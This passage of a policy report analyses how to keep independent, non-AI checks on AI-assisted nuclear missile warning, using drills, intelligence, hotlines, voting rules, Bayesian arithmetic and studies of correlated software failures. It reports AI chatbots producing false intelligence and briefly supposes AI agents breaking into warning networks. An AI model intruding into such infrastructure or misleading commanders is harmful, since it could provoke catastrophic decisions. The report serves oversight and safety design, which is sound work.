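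The experiments offer indirect support for this concern. In Rosbach's experiment, more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with perfect practice scores switched after 18% of the AI's suggestions, compared with more than 25% for people who got every practice round wrong. These results compare people with different levels of skill, so they don't measure how quickly one person's skill fades.

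Regular drills with the AI switched off would keep operators in practice and show how many minutes the manual channel takes. Crews should also practise with the AI running but giving wrong answers, since a convincing error is more dangerous than an outage. The planted errors should include missed missiles as well as false alarms.

Such drills take a long time to show whether a crew is reliable because, as with a filter, a perfect score on a few tests may prove little. To be 95% confident that a crew accepts fewer than 5% of wrong verdicts, trainers would have to see it catch 59 planted errors in a row, which would take more than a year at one a week. Crews that expect planted errors will also be more suspicious than usual, so they may do better in drills than on an ordinary night.

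A realistic drill can be mistaken for a real attack, as happened in November 1979 when a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live display. Drills should run on equipment with no connection to the live warning network, and voice reports should carry the "exercise" prefix. A backup site could run the drills while the main site kept monitoring for real attacks.

Drills can also teach bad habits. In an experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues found that participants who had worked against a countdown kept working quickly after it disappeared. A crew that trains only for speed may rush even when it has time to recheck a warning.

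### Tired people and too much data

People also make mistakes, especially when they are tired or frightened. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In Swaroop's controlled puzzle experiments, time pressure cut the average score of people without AI from 0.66 to 0.51, well below what people scored with AI.

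This is a strong argument against replacing AI with tired people, but a weaker one against keeping both. The AI can keep producing the fast assessment, and the manual channel is useful if its mistakes tend to come at different times from the AI's. That might not hold in a crisis, because fear could make the crew more willing to believe a false warning. Set questions would help, such as how many objects the radar detects and where they will land, because an officer can answer them without first deciding whether a war has begun.

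The other objection is that there may be too much data for anyone to read. Hayes reports that staff at the main satellite ground station see between six and 20 missile launches on a quiet shift, while recent wars have involved hundreds in a day. If a voice report takes 20 seconds (an invented figure), reporting 100 launches one by one would take 33 minutes, longer than an intercontinental missile's flight.

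However, a simple count from ordinary software would be enough to check a warning of a mass attack, so nobody needs to read out every launch. The theatre script already lets an operator report "multiple" launches in one message.

A small attack during a regional war would be much harder for a manual channel to pick out. A few missiles could not destroy hundreds of silos, so the president would usually have less reason to launch before they landed. The exception is a small attack on Washington or the command system, when the officer would have the least time and the fewest tracks to judge from.

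## Evidence from outside the sensors

Warning sensors can't show why someone launched a missile. Intelligence about the other side's preparations and motives can help explain it, as can what the other side says when asked. Neither kind of evidence comes through the sensors, so a fault in the sensors, or in the AI that filters their data, does not by itself corrupt it.

### What intelligence adds to an alarm

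Strategic warning is evidence from before any launch that an attack is coming. The signs might include submarines leaving port in unusual numbers, bombers moving to other airfields, or leaders going to shelters. Analysts collect this evidence over hours or days from satellite photographs, intercepted messages and human sources, so a watch officer can have an assessment before an alarm starts.

The assessment affects how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system shows a convincing false attack on one night in 1,000 and would always show a real one. If the chance of an attack tonight was one in ten million before the alarm, it is about one in 10,000 afterward. In a crisis where the chance was already one in 1,000, the same alarm raises it to about 50%. Nobody can measure the chances before the alarm, but analysts can often say whether tonight is more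 like the quiet night or the crisis.

Seeing no preparations still can't rule out an attack. Suppose analysts would miss the preparations for one attack in five (also an invented figure). Seeing none then cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of five at most, which would lower an even chance of attack after an alarm to about one in six. An attacker also has some control over how much analysts see. Silo missiles need little visible preparation because crews keep them ready to fire, and a planner who knows that calm reassures the other side has a reason to attack during a calm period. Analysts can also misread the preparations they do see. In October 1973 Israeli intelligence saw Egyptian and Syrian forces massing and still judged war unlikely.

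Intelligence can also make a false alarm more believable. Under RYaN, a Soviet programme in the early 1980s, KGB officers abroad were told to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear strike, such as lights burning late in ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that because Moscow had asked for alarming details, his colleagues reported ones they did not believe. RYaN was under way when Soviet satellites gave a false warning of missiles in September 1983.

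Strategic warning takes almost no decision time to consult if analysts have written it down beforehand. During an alarm, analysts can answer some new questions quickly, such as whether the other side's leader is abroad, but new photographs and intercepts usually take hours to collect and interpret, by which time an intercontinental missile would have landed.

### When analysts use language models

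CNN reported on 18 September that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, because of a false intelligence report. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, which the resulting report described as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error.

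The story comes from CNN's anonymous sources. Other outlets, including AFP in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), repeated it without adding sources, so their articles are not independent evidence. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

If the account is right, the second use of AI mattered as much as the first, because it made a chatbot's mistake look like a document that officers were used to trusting. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that, according to officials, the government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information. People caught the mistake by going back to the evidence, much as officers did in 1979. But a ship moves slowly, and the officials could call off the boarding until the last moment, whereas an officer checking an intelligence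 report during a missile alarm would have only minutes.

An intelligence report prepared with a language model is no longer a non-AI channel, even if a person signs it. Suppose an AI-assisted warning system reports an attack, and the duty officer turns to an intelligence summary that a language model wrote that morning. If the summary exaggerates the other side's preparations, the officer will take it as independent support for the alarm. The error can also spread if another analyst's chatbot finds the false report in a database and cites it as corroboration.

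American agencies were using such tools well before 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that a contractor, Rhombus Power, used generative AI in a 2019 project for the Defense Intelligence Agency. The company later used it to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty. One correct forecast is weak evidence of accuracy unless we also know how many forecasts were wrong. Rhombus also says it alerts government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches, and such intelligence would change how an officer interprets an alarm.

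Staff at an aircraft design institute in Chengdu, China, also wrote that language models invent aircraft specifications and get radar parameters wrong, according to *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026), a MiGFlug blog post relaying the South China Morning Post.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned about this a week before CNN's story. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), a speech at an Arms Control Association event, he argued that the most serious risks may come from AI speeding up decisions and shaping "what commanders believe to be true", rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons. His warning covered the conventional military and intelligence systems around nuclear decisions, which debates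 about who controls the launch order tend to leave out. The speech revisited his article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), and he thought a year of progress in AI had made the risks worse.

Shanahan distinguished automation bias, which he called a familiar risk, from "epistemic capture", which he considered more insidious. The latter phrase suggests a commander whose whole picture of events has come through AI. An officer with automation bias accepts the machine's answer despite contrary evidence, but a captured commander would have no contrary evidence to consider, so training in scepticism would not help much. On that reading, the remedy is to preserve some evidence that has not passed through AI.

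The speech is a warning by an experienced official, and the ship is one conventional case in which the check worked. Intelligence produced without AI can also be badly wrong, as it was in 2002 when American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Banning AI from intelligence could also cause agencies to miss the one intercept that matters, because they collect more than people can read.

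A more practical arrangement would keep a small part of the work free of AI. Analysts could maintain a one-page list of perhaps ten indicators, such as the number of submarines at sea and the location of the bombers. They would update it from original photographs and intercepts every few hours, noting the source and time of each entry. They could use AI in other reports but would mark where they had done so. The list would not be fully independent of AI if a model chose which photographs the analysts saw, so the agencies would have to select those by hand or on a fixed schedule.

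### Notices sent before a launch

Governments have also set up ways to notify each other of launches and to talk during a crisis. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Channel | Status in November 2026 | Wait for an answer during an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| US-Russian launch notices | The 1988 agreement has no expiry date; probably still in use | None, because the notice comes first |
| US and Russian risk reduction centres | Probably working, with less routine traffic | Minutes to pass a message; longer for an explanation |
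| US-Russian leaders' hotline | Probably available; current use unconfirmed | 10 to 15 minutes at best; about an hour in 1967 |
| US-Russian joint warning-data centre | Never opened | Perhaps a minute or two, if built |
| US-Chinese defence hotline | Restored after a suspension, little used | Possibly hours, or no answer |
| US-Chinese AI-incident channel | Agreed, with no public sign that it has begun work | Unknown |

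In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices go through nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, which opened the same year and are staffed around the clock.

Advance notice of a launch takes up no decision time because it arrives before the alarm. An officer or an ordinary program only has to compare the new track with a list of expected launches. The notice has to reach the crew, and in Russia it did not before the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995.

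An attacker could announce a test as cover for an attack, but the notice is specific enough to check. If it describes one missile flying from northern Russia to the Kamchatka peninsula, 200 missiles wouldn't match it, and neither would one missile heading for Montana. A false notice could still give the attacker a few minutes while the missile's early flight matched the announced path.

Russia suspended New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, in 2023 and stopped sending the notices it required. Russia said it would continue to observe the 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026 and has no agreed successor (Gulf News, *"No winners in nuclear war"*). The risk reduction centres therefore have fewer routine messages to exchange, though their other agreements did not end with the treaty.

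The centres can also pass a message at short notice. In November 2024 Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads. The Kremlin said it had sent the United States an automatic warning 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed that a warning came through the risk reduction channel shortly beforehand.

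Launch notification agreements cover other countries less well. Russia and China have had one since 2009. India and Pakistan notify each other of ballistic missile tests, and more than 140 states have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement that includes launch notices. China has not joined the code. It gave the United States some notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but no standing agreement between the two countries required it to.

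### Asking during an alarm

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963, after American officials had needed about twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline carries text rather than voice because written words are easier to translate accurately and give leaders time to think.

The time leaders need to think makes the hotline slow to use during an alarm. When Premier Alexei Kosygin used it at the start of the Arab-Israeli war in June 1967, President Johnson's reply left Washington about an hour later. A rehearsed exchange today might be faster. If we allow, using invented numbers, three minutes to write a question, two to send and translate it, five for the other leader to find out what has happened, and three for the answer, the total is 13 minutes. That is nearly half the flight time of an intercontinental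 missile, and could be the entire flight time of a submarine-launched one.

Governments with hotlines do not always call or answer when they should. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The two militaries have a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, and India publicly admitted the accident two days later. Kurt Campbell, a senior White House official, said in 2021 that the few times the United States had used its hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

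Even a prompt denial may provide no evidence either way, because an attacker would probably deny attacking just as an innocent government would. An attacker might also ask for ten minutes to investigate, since the delay would give its missiles time to get closer.

An answer is more useful if the country that asked can verify it. A government might say that it launched one missile by accident, name the silo, and predict where the missile will land. The country that asked could then use radar to check the number of missiles and the path. A leader could also order bombers to stay on the ground or submarines to surface, but that would take longer to verify. The answer might also be honest but wrong, if commanders had not yet told the leader about an unauthorised launch.

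A leader who calls to ask "are you attacking us?" also reveals that their warning system shows an attack, and the other side may conclude that a launch against it is minutes away. Despite that risk, a 1971 agreement obliges Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects and the situation could lead to nuclear war.

The president may lose no decision time if duty officers send the question to the other government while the assessment continues. If the president decides to hold the launch order until a reply arrives, the whole wait comes out of decision time. Both governments should also keep human translators on the line, because translation by a trained model would make the check depend on AI again.

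Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the hotline itself is in daily working order. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said the two presidents had a secure line but were not using it. Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen two years later. Their declaration of 19 November, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It does not mention hotlines, and Gulf News notes that it sets no deadline or format for the talks.

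### The warning-data centre that never opened

The United States and Russia once arranged to watch missile-warning data together, which is a better check than a telephone call. At the end of 1999, when governments feared that computers would misread the year 2000, Russian officers spent several weeks in Colorado watching the data beside American officers. The data included launches of short-range Russian missiles against Chechnya.

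In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a permanent version, the Joint Data Exchange Center, in Moscow. Each country would have supplied its own processed satellite and radar data on launches around the world. The project stalled over taxes and legal liability, and then over wider disputes, including missile defence. Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised in 2009 to revive it, but the centre still did not open.

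The centre could have answered within a minute or two, since both countries' officers would already have been looking at the data. If a Russian satellite reported American missiles, the Russian officers could have checked whether the American feed showed a launch. This would have been especially useful to Russia, which has too few satellites of its own for reliable coverage.

An attacker could falsify the feed as easily as a leader could lie on the telephone, at least for a few minutes. But over several years, each side could build up a record by comparing the feed with hundreds of launches its own sensors had also detected, and a sudden interruption would be a warning. However, the centre would have shared processed data, so a modern version would need a rule against AI filtering before the data reached the shared screens.

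### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China confirmed it the next day in nearly the same words, as ChinaTechNews reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The channel does not seem to have started operating. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according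 to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The planned channel is for incidents involving advanced AI models, so it may be of little use in a missile alarm. It might help if an AI system caused the alarm, for example by breaking into a warning network. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says he thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction. He also says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive infrastructure was not deliberate.

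A government might not know the answer. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, observe that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The US government could therefore deny an intrusion in good faith while a company's agents were carrying it out. This is less of a problem with missiles, since a military should know what it has launched.

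The defence hotline would be the more natural channel for asking about a missile, but it has failed for political reasons. China suspended it in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post. Their defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, and the two governments have promised to finish a memorandum on it.

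Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for regular contact in the title of their paper, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The experience of 2022 supports them, because a line that one side cuts off during a dispute over Taiwan is likely to be unavailable when a false alarm would be most dangerous. Launch notices would be a good place to build the habit because they are routine, each side can check them, and the other side already has the information by the time an alarm begins.

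## How to combine channels so that one fault does not deceive them all

During an alarm, a commander may have an AI-assisted satellite warning, a radar report, an officer's own reading of the data and an intelligence assessment, and they may disagree. Some rule, written or unwritten, has to combine them into one judgement. A good rule can make several mediocre channels together far more reliable than any one of them, as long as they don't all make the same mistake at once.

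### Voting

Suppose each channel gives a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when there is no attack, and misses 5% of real attacks. Suppose also that the channels are independent, so an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. (These figures are invented, as are the other error rates and attack probabilities in this section's worked examples.)

If the commander requires both of two channels to report an attack, a false alarm needs two errors at once, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. But both channels detect a real attack only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so the rule misses 9.75% of attacks. Acting on a report from either channel misses fewer attacks but causes more false alarms.

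With three channels, the commander can require any two. A false alarm then needs two or three false reports, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The same sum with a 5% error rate gives 0.73% for missed attacks.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Any of three | 2.97% | 0.01% |
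| Both of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.73% |

Requiring two of three channels to agree before issuing a warning produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks than relying on a single channel. No channel can cause a false alarm by itself, and if one misses an attack, the other two can still trigger the warning.

NORAD used a version of this rule during the Cold War, according to a passage by Blair that Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote in their *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”*. It gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive reports from any two justified high confidence in an attack. In quiet times, intelligence was not positive, so the satellites and radars both had to report missiles. In a crisis, intelligence might already be positive, and then a report from either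 one was enough. With the error rates above, that change raises the false alarm rate about 200-fold, from 0.01% to 1.99%. Blair pointed out this danger. Whether NORAD still uses the formula isn't public.

### How much an alarm should change the odds

Voting ignores how strong each report is and how likely an attack was beforehand. Bayes' rule takes both into account:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if there is an attack ÷ chance of the report if there isn't).

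Suppose the prior, the probability of an attack on a given day before any alarm, is one in a million. An AI detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Its alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99/0.001 = 990, which raises the probability to only about 0.1%. This is because a million days, or about 2,700 years, would contain on average one attack and about 1,000 false alarms.

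If an independent second channel detects 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of days, its confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.95/0.01 = 95 and raises the probability to about 8.6%. Over the million days, it would confirm about 10 of the 1,000 false alarms.

Suppose instead that a shared fault makes the second channel repeat 20% of the AI's 1,000 false alarms, or 200. By coincidence, it also errs on 1% of the other 800, for a total of 208. Its confirmation now multiplies the odds of an attack by only 0.95/0.208, or about 4.6, which brings the probability to about 0.5%. The shared fault would be very hard to detect from the second channel's own record, because that channel's overall false-alarm rate rises only from 1% to 1.02%.

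A crisis changes the prior. The table repeats the calculation for a day when the chance of an attack was already one in 1,000.

| Evidence | Probability of attack, quiet day | Probability of attack, crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| AI alarm alone | 0.1% | 50% |
| Independent second channel confirms | 8.6% | 99% |
| Second channel with the shared fault confirms | 0.5% | 82% |
| Independent second channel sees nothing | 0.005% | 5% |
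| Second channel with the shared fault sees nothing | 0.006% | 6% |

On the crisis day, a president who wrongly believed the channels were independent would put the chance of a false alarm at about 1% when it was really 18%.

The last two rows barely differ. The shared fault makes the second channel much more likely to agree with a false alarm, so its agreement is much weaker evidence of an attack. But the channel still contradicts most false alarms, so its disagreement is nearly as strong evidence of a false alarm as it would be without the shared fault. A check that isn't fully independent can therefore still be good at exposing false alarms, though nobody should rely on it to confirm an attack.

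Bayes' rule also shows the problem with counting intelligence as an ordinary vote. If the second channel alone reported missiles on the crisis day, the chance of an attack would be about 9%, yet under NORAD's formula, the report would have counted as high confidence.

Nobody can measure the prior probability of an attack, so *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, which applies the method to American warning sensors, treats probability as a degree of belief. Two analysts could therefore both calculate correctly and reach different answers. How much certainty a president needs depends on the planned response. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four policies, from launching only after an impact to launching earlier on an assessment, because the choice among them depends partly on how reliable the warning is.

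### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several supposedly separate channels fail together. In 1987, Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false warnings on the same day unless they shared a failure mode, according to notes in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (2018).

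Adding channels can't remove false alarms caused by a fault that all the channels share. If each channel gives a false alarm 1% of the time and one shared cause produces a tenth of those alarms, requiring two channels to agree gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.11%, compared with 0.01% if the channels were independent. Requiring ten channels to agree would still leave 0.1%.

Shared data is the most obvious way for one fault to mislead two AI models. Both may use the same satellite feed or be trained on the same labelled launches and simulated attacks. They may also run on the same software. Theatre and strategic warning share equipment, and Hayes warns that a wrong setting or a failure in it could affect both.

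Channels that look separate on a diagram can also share power, cooling or cables. Don Norman, a design specialist, gives an example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). A DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic lines, but they all ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident that destroyed that part cut them all.

Crews with the same training can also share a fault. Shared expectations are even harder to prevent, because a single intelligence bulletin about an imminent attack could make the satellite crew, the radar crew and the president's advisers all more likely to believe a false alarm.

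Ignoring these connections can make a safety calculation far too optimistic. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose an event tree, a diagram that traces an AI's invented threat data past each safeguard and is used to calculate the chance that all of them fail. Suppose the AI gives one false alarm every 1,000 days, and a second channel and a crew each wrongly accept 1% of them. If the two err independently, a false alarm gets past both about once in 27,000 years. But if the second channel accepts 20.8%, as in the shared-fault example, and a crew that sees two agreeing reports accepts half, it happens about once in 26 years. The second set of numbers would have to come from assessing human and organisational failures, which Saltini and Pan acknowledge such methods do poorly.

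### The experiment on independent programs

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared software faults through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the outputs are put to a majority vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether the programs failed independently.

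Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. The task happened to resemble missile warning, since the program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and then all of them ran on the same million random cases.

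Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and on two of those, eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases.

Different programmers made the same subtle mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities.

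Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students replied that the student programmers had used a casual method and that a more disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that this experiment had never tested whether the programs failed independently. Counting identical faults can't show that, because different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also reported that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had repeated the test with 20 programs and reached the same conclusion they had.

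Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, but voting still reduced failures greatly in their experiment, and they didn't claim otherwise. Their published counts imply that a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, and a majority vote of three programs on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one.

The comparison with missile warning is also imperfect because all 27 programs received identical inputs, while a satellite and a radar observe different things. The errors of the two sensors should overlap less, as long as the same program doesn't process data from both.

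### Sagan's case against adding more checks

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan extended his criticism of the Cold War warning system to the guarding of nuclear sites. He gave three reasons why adding guards could make a site less secure.

An added part can cause a failure that defeats everything else. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe how, in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke loose, blocked the coolant and partly melted the core. The warning system's own test software and line-check messages caused similar failures in 1979 and 1980.

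Another problem is shirking, when people check less carefully because they expect someone else to catch the error. Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed in 2004, apparently because of switches installed upside down. Suppose one officer working alone would catch 95% of false alarms. If adding a second officer makes both careless enough to catch only 75% each, the pair catches 1 − 0.25² = 94%, slightly fewer than one officer alone.

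Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, or taking more risks because the system seems safer. For example, a government that trusted its new checks might keep more missiles ready for immediate launch. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers bypass safety measures that get in the way of their jobs. A warning crew might likewise bypass a slow second check.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, thought Sagan had identified real problems but had no data on their size. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the conclusion depended on the model. Sagan's example took 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness for each guard added, so a force of six was useless. When Bunn reduced each guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, adding guards made the force much more effective at first, then slowly less so. With a 5% reduction,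 the force's effectiveness approached 100%. He recommended using exercises to find out which assumption was closer to the truth.

A later simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but it too depended on assumptions about how guards behave. Dulac and colleagues accept that duplication adds complexity, but point out that engineers can also make systems simpler and separate their parts. In air traffic control, for example, controllers handle separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes.

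To keep one fault from deceiving every missile-warning channel, one well-separated non-AI channel is preferable to several extra ones that share equipment. Commanders can also measure how much less carefully crews check when a second crew is on duty, by planting the same errors with one crew and then with two.

### A second AI or a non-AI channel

Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, suggests using several AI algorithms trained on different data, so that bad data is less likely to mislead all of them. He also wants independent sources to check the AI, and he wants the warning system to still work without it. Using several algorithms does not replace either of these safeguards.

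Training two models on different data would help if one dataset contained mislabelled launches. But both developers would still have to simulate a nuclear attack, and their simulations might be similar. Inputs designed to fool one model also often fool others trained for the same task.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) offers some indirect evidence by repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents. Using 23 models and three programming languages, the agents wrote 69 programs for the same interceptor problem, and 48 passed the initial test. In a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. These shared failures often involved programs from different agents and in different languages, and Ron and colleagues traced many of them to difficult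 or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still reduced average failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. These were ordinary programs written by AI, not trained models that classify missile tracks, so the numbers don't apply directly to such models. But the results suggest that buying from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

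A second AI can be much more accurate than a simple non-AI channel and still be a worse check on the first AI, if it repeats more of the first AI's false alarms. Suppose the second AI matches the first, with 99% detection and a false alarm on one day in a thousand, but repeats 20% of the first AI's false alarms. Its confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by about 5. Confirmation from a non-AI channel with 95% detection and a false alarm on one day in a hundred multiplies the odds by about 32, if that channel repeats only 2% of the first AI's false alarms for shared reasons.

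The second AI would beat a fully independent version of that non-AI channel only if it repeated fewer than about 1% of the first AI's false alarms. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 false alarms from the first AI, none of them repeated by the second. At one false alarm every 1,000 days, collecting them would take more than 800 years. Testers could use the thousands of ordinary false tracks instead, but those may not resemble the rare fault that produces a convincing false attack. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently when those programs must be extremely reliable.

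A check that doesn't use AI isn't necessarily independent of one that does. A fixed rule reading the same satellite data as the AI might mistake the same patch of sunlight for a missile launch. A second AI reading radar data could be a better check, because it would have different evidence. The best check uses a different sensor and no trained model.

A second AI is more useful for catching missed attacks. It might detect a dim or unusual missile that both the first AI and a fixed rule failed to detect, and alert a person.

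### When a channel goes silent

A blank radar screen is evidence against an attack if the radar is working. If someone has destroyed the radar, the blank screen may be evidence that an attack is under way.

Suppose a channel is out of service 1% of the time for ordinary reasons, and an attacker would disable it in 30% of attacks. If the channel stops working, the odds of an attack rise about 30-fold. If it is working and detects nothing, the odds fall to about one twenty-eighth of their previous level. But if the commander can't tell whether the channel is dead or working and detecting nothing, the odds fall only to about a third, and the channel loses most of its value.

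NORAD worried that an unexplained outage might be sabotage. According to passages from Blair quoted by Barrett and colleagues, in a crisis it would treat the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a positive sign of attack. Under the two-of-three formula, alarming intelligence and a failed sensor could therefore have produced a high-confidence warning even though no sensor had detected a missile.

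An outage is some evidence of an attack, but the 30-fold figure assumes that the outage is unrelated to the AI's alarm. If a network fault caused the alarm and also cut off the second channel, the outage is not evidence of an attack. Conventional war can also disable a sensor, as the drone attacks on Russian radars showed in 2024.

The channel should therefore be checked continually. Hayes notes that American warning radars also track satellites. A simple program could check that a radar was reporting known satellites at the expected times and in the right part of the sky. If the radar passed that check but reported no missile when one should already have risen above the horizon, that would be good evidence of a false alarm. A non-AI channel also needs at least the reporting that the 2011 instruction requires for theatre warning, where crews must immediately report any change in capability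 that they expect to last more than two minutes, with its cause and the estimated time of repair.

### Rules to settle before an alarm

To keep the data paths separate, engineers should trace each one from the sensor to the commander's screen and list everything the paths share, including power supplies, clocks and software libraries. They would have to repeat this after every upgrade, because a routine update could introduce an AI component into the second channel. A STRATCOM office already controls changes to the warning architecture through review boards and could add this check.

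Drills with the AI off would also reveal hidden dependence between the channels, such as radar software that needs the AI to direct its search. In drills that feed the AI false data, testers should count how often the second channel repeats the error, because that count matters more than the channel's overall error rate.

The rule for disagreement should say what happens in each case:

| AI-assisted channel | Non-AI channel | What the crew does |
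|---|---|---|
| Reports an attack | Reports an attack | Sends both reports separately, naming each sensor and anything the channels share |
| Reports an attack | Works, should see the attack by now, and sees nothing | Sends the warning marked "contradicted" and keeps watching |
| Reports an attack | Is out of action | Sends the warning marked "one source", with the cause of the outage if known |
| Reports nothing | Reports an attack | Sends the warning marked "one source" and checks what the AI discarded |

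When channels disagree, systems in other industries can simply switch to a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a control system on the Airbus A310 that disconnected itself if its two programs differed too much, because the aircraft could land without it. On a Swedish railway, disagreement turned the signals red. Missile warning has no equally safe state, because dismissing a real attack could be disastrous, as could acting on a false alarm. The closest equivalent is holding the launch order, which is reasonably safe as long as the submarines and their communications can survive an attack.

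Different actions can use different voting rules. Any one channel could be enough to wake senior officers and start a conference, since a mistake at that stage does little harm. Recommending a launch could require agreement between two channels that share no trained model, sensor or data line, with a recent test to support the claim that they are independent.

A government could also demand stronger evidence from one channel when the other is missing. Barrett and colleagues quote a book edited by Podvig that describes a Russian system that works this way. The system can send a missile-attack signal on radar data alone, but it may then apply stricter criteria and track the objects for longer.

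## How many minutes each check costs

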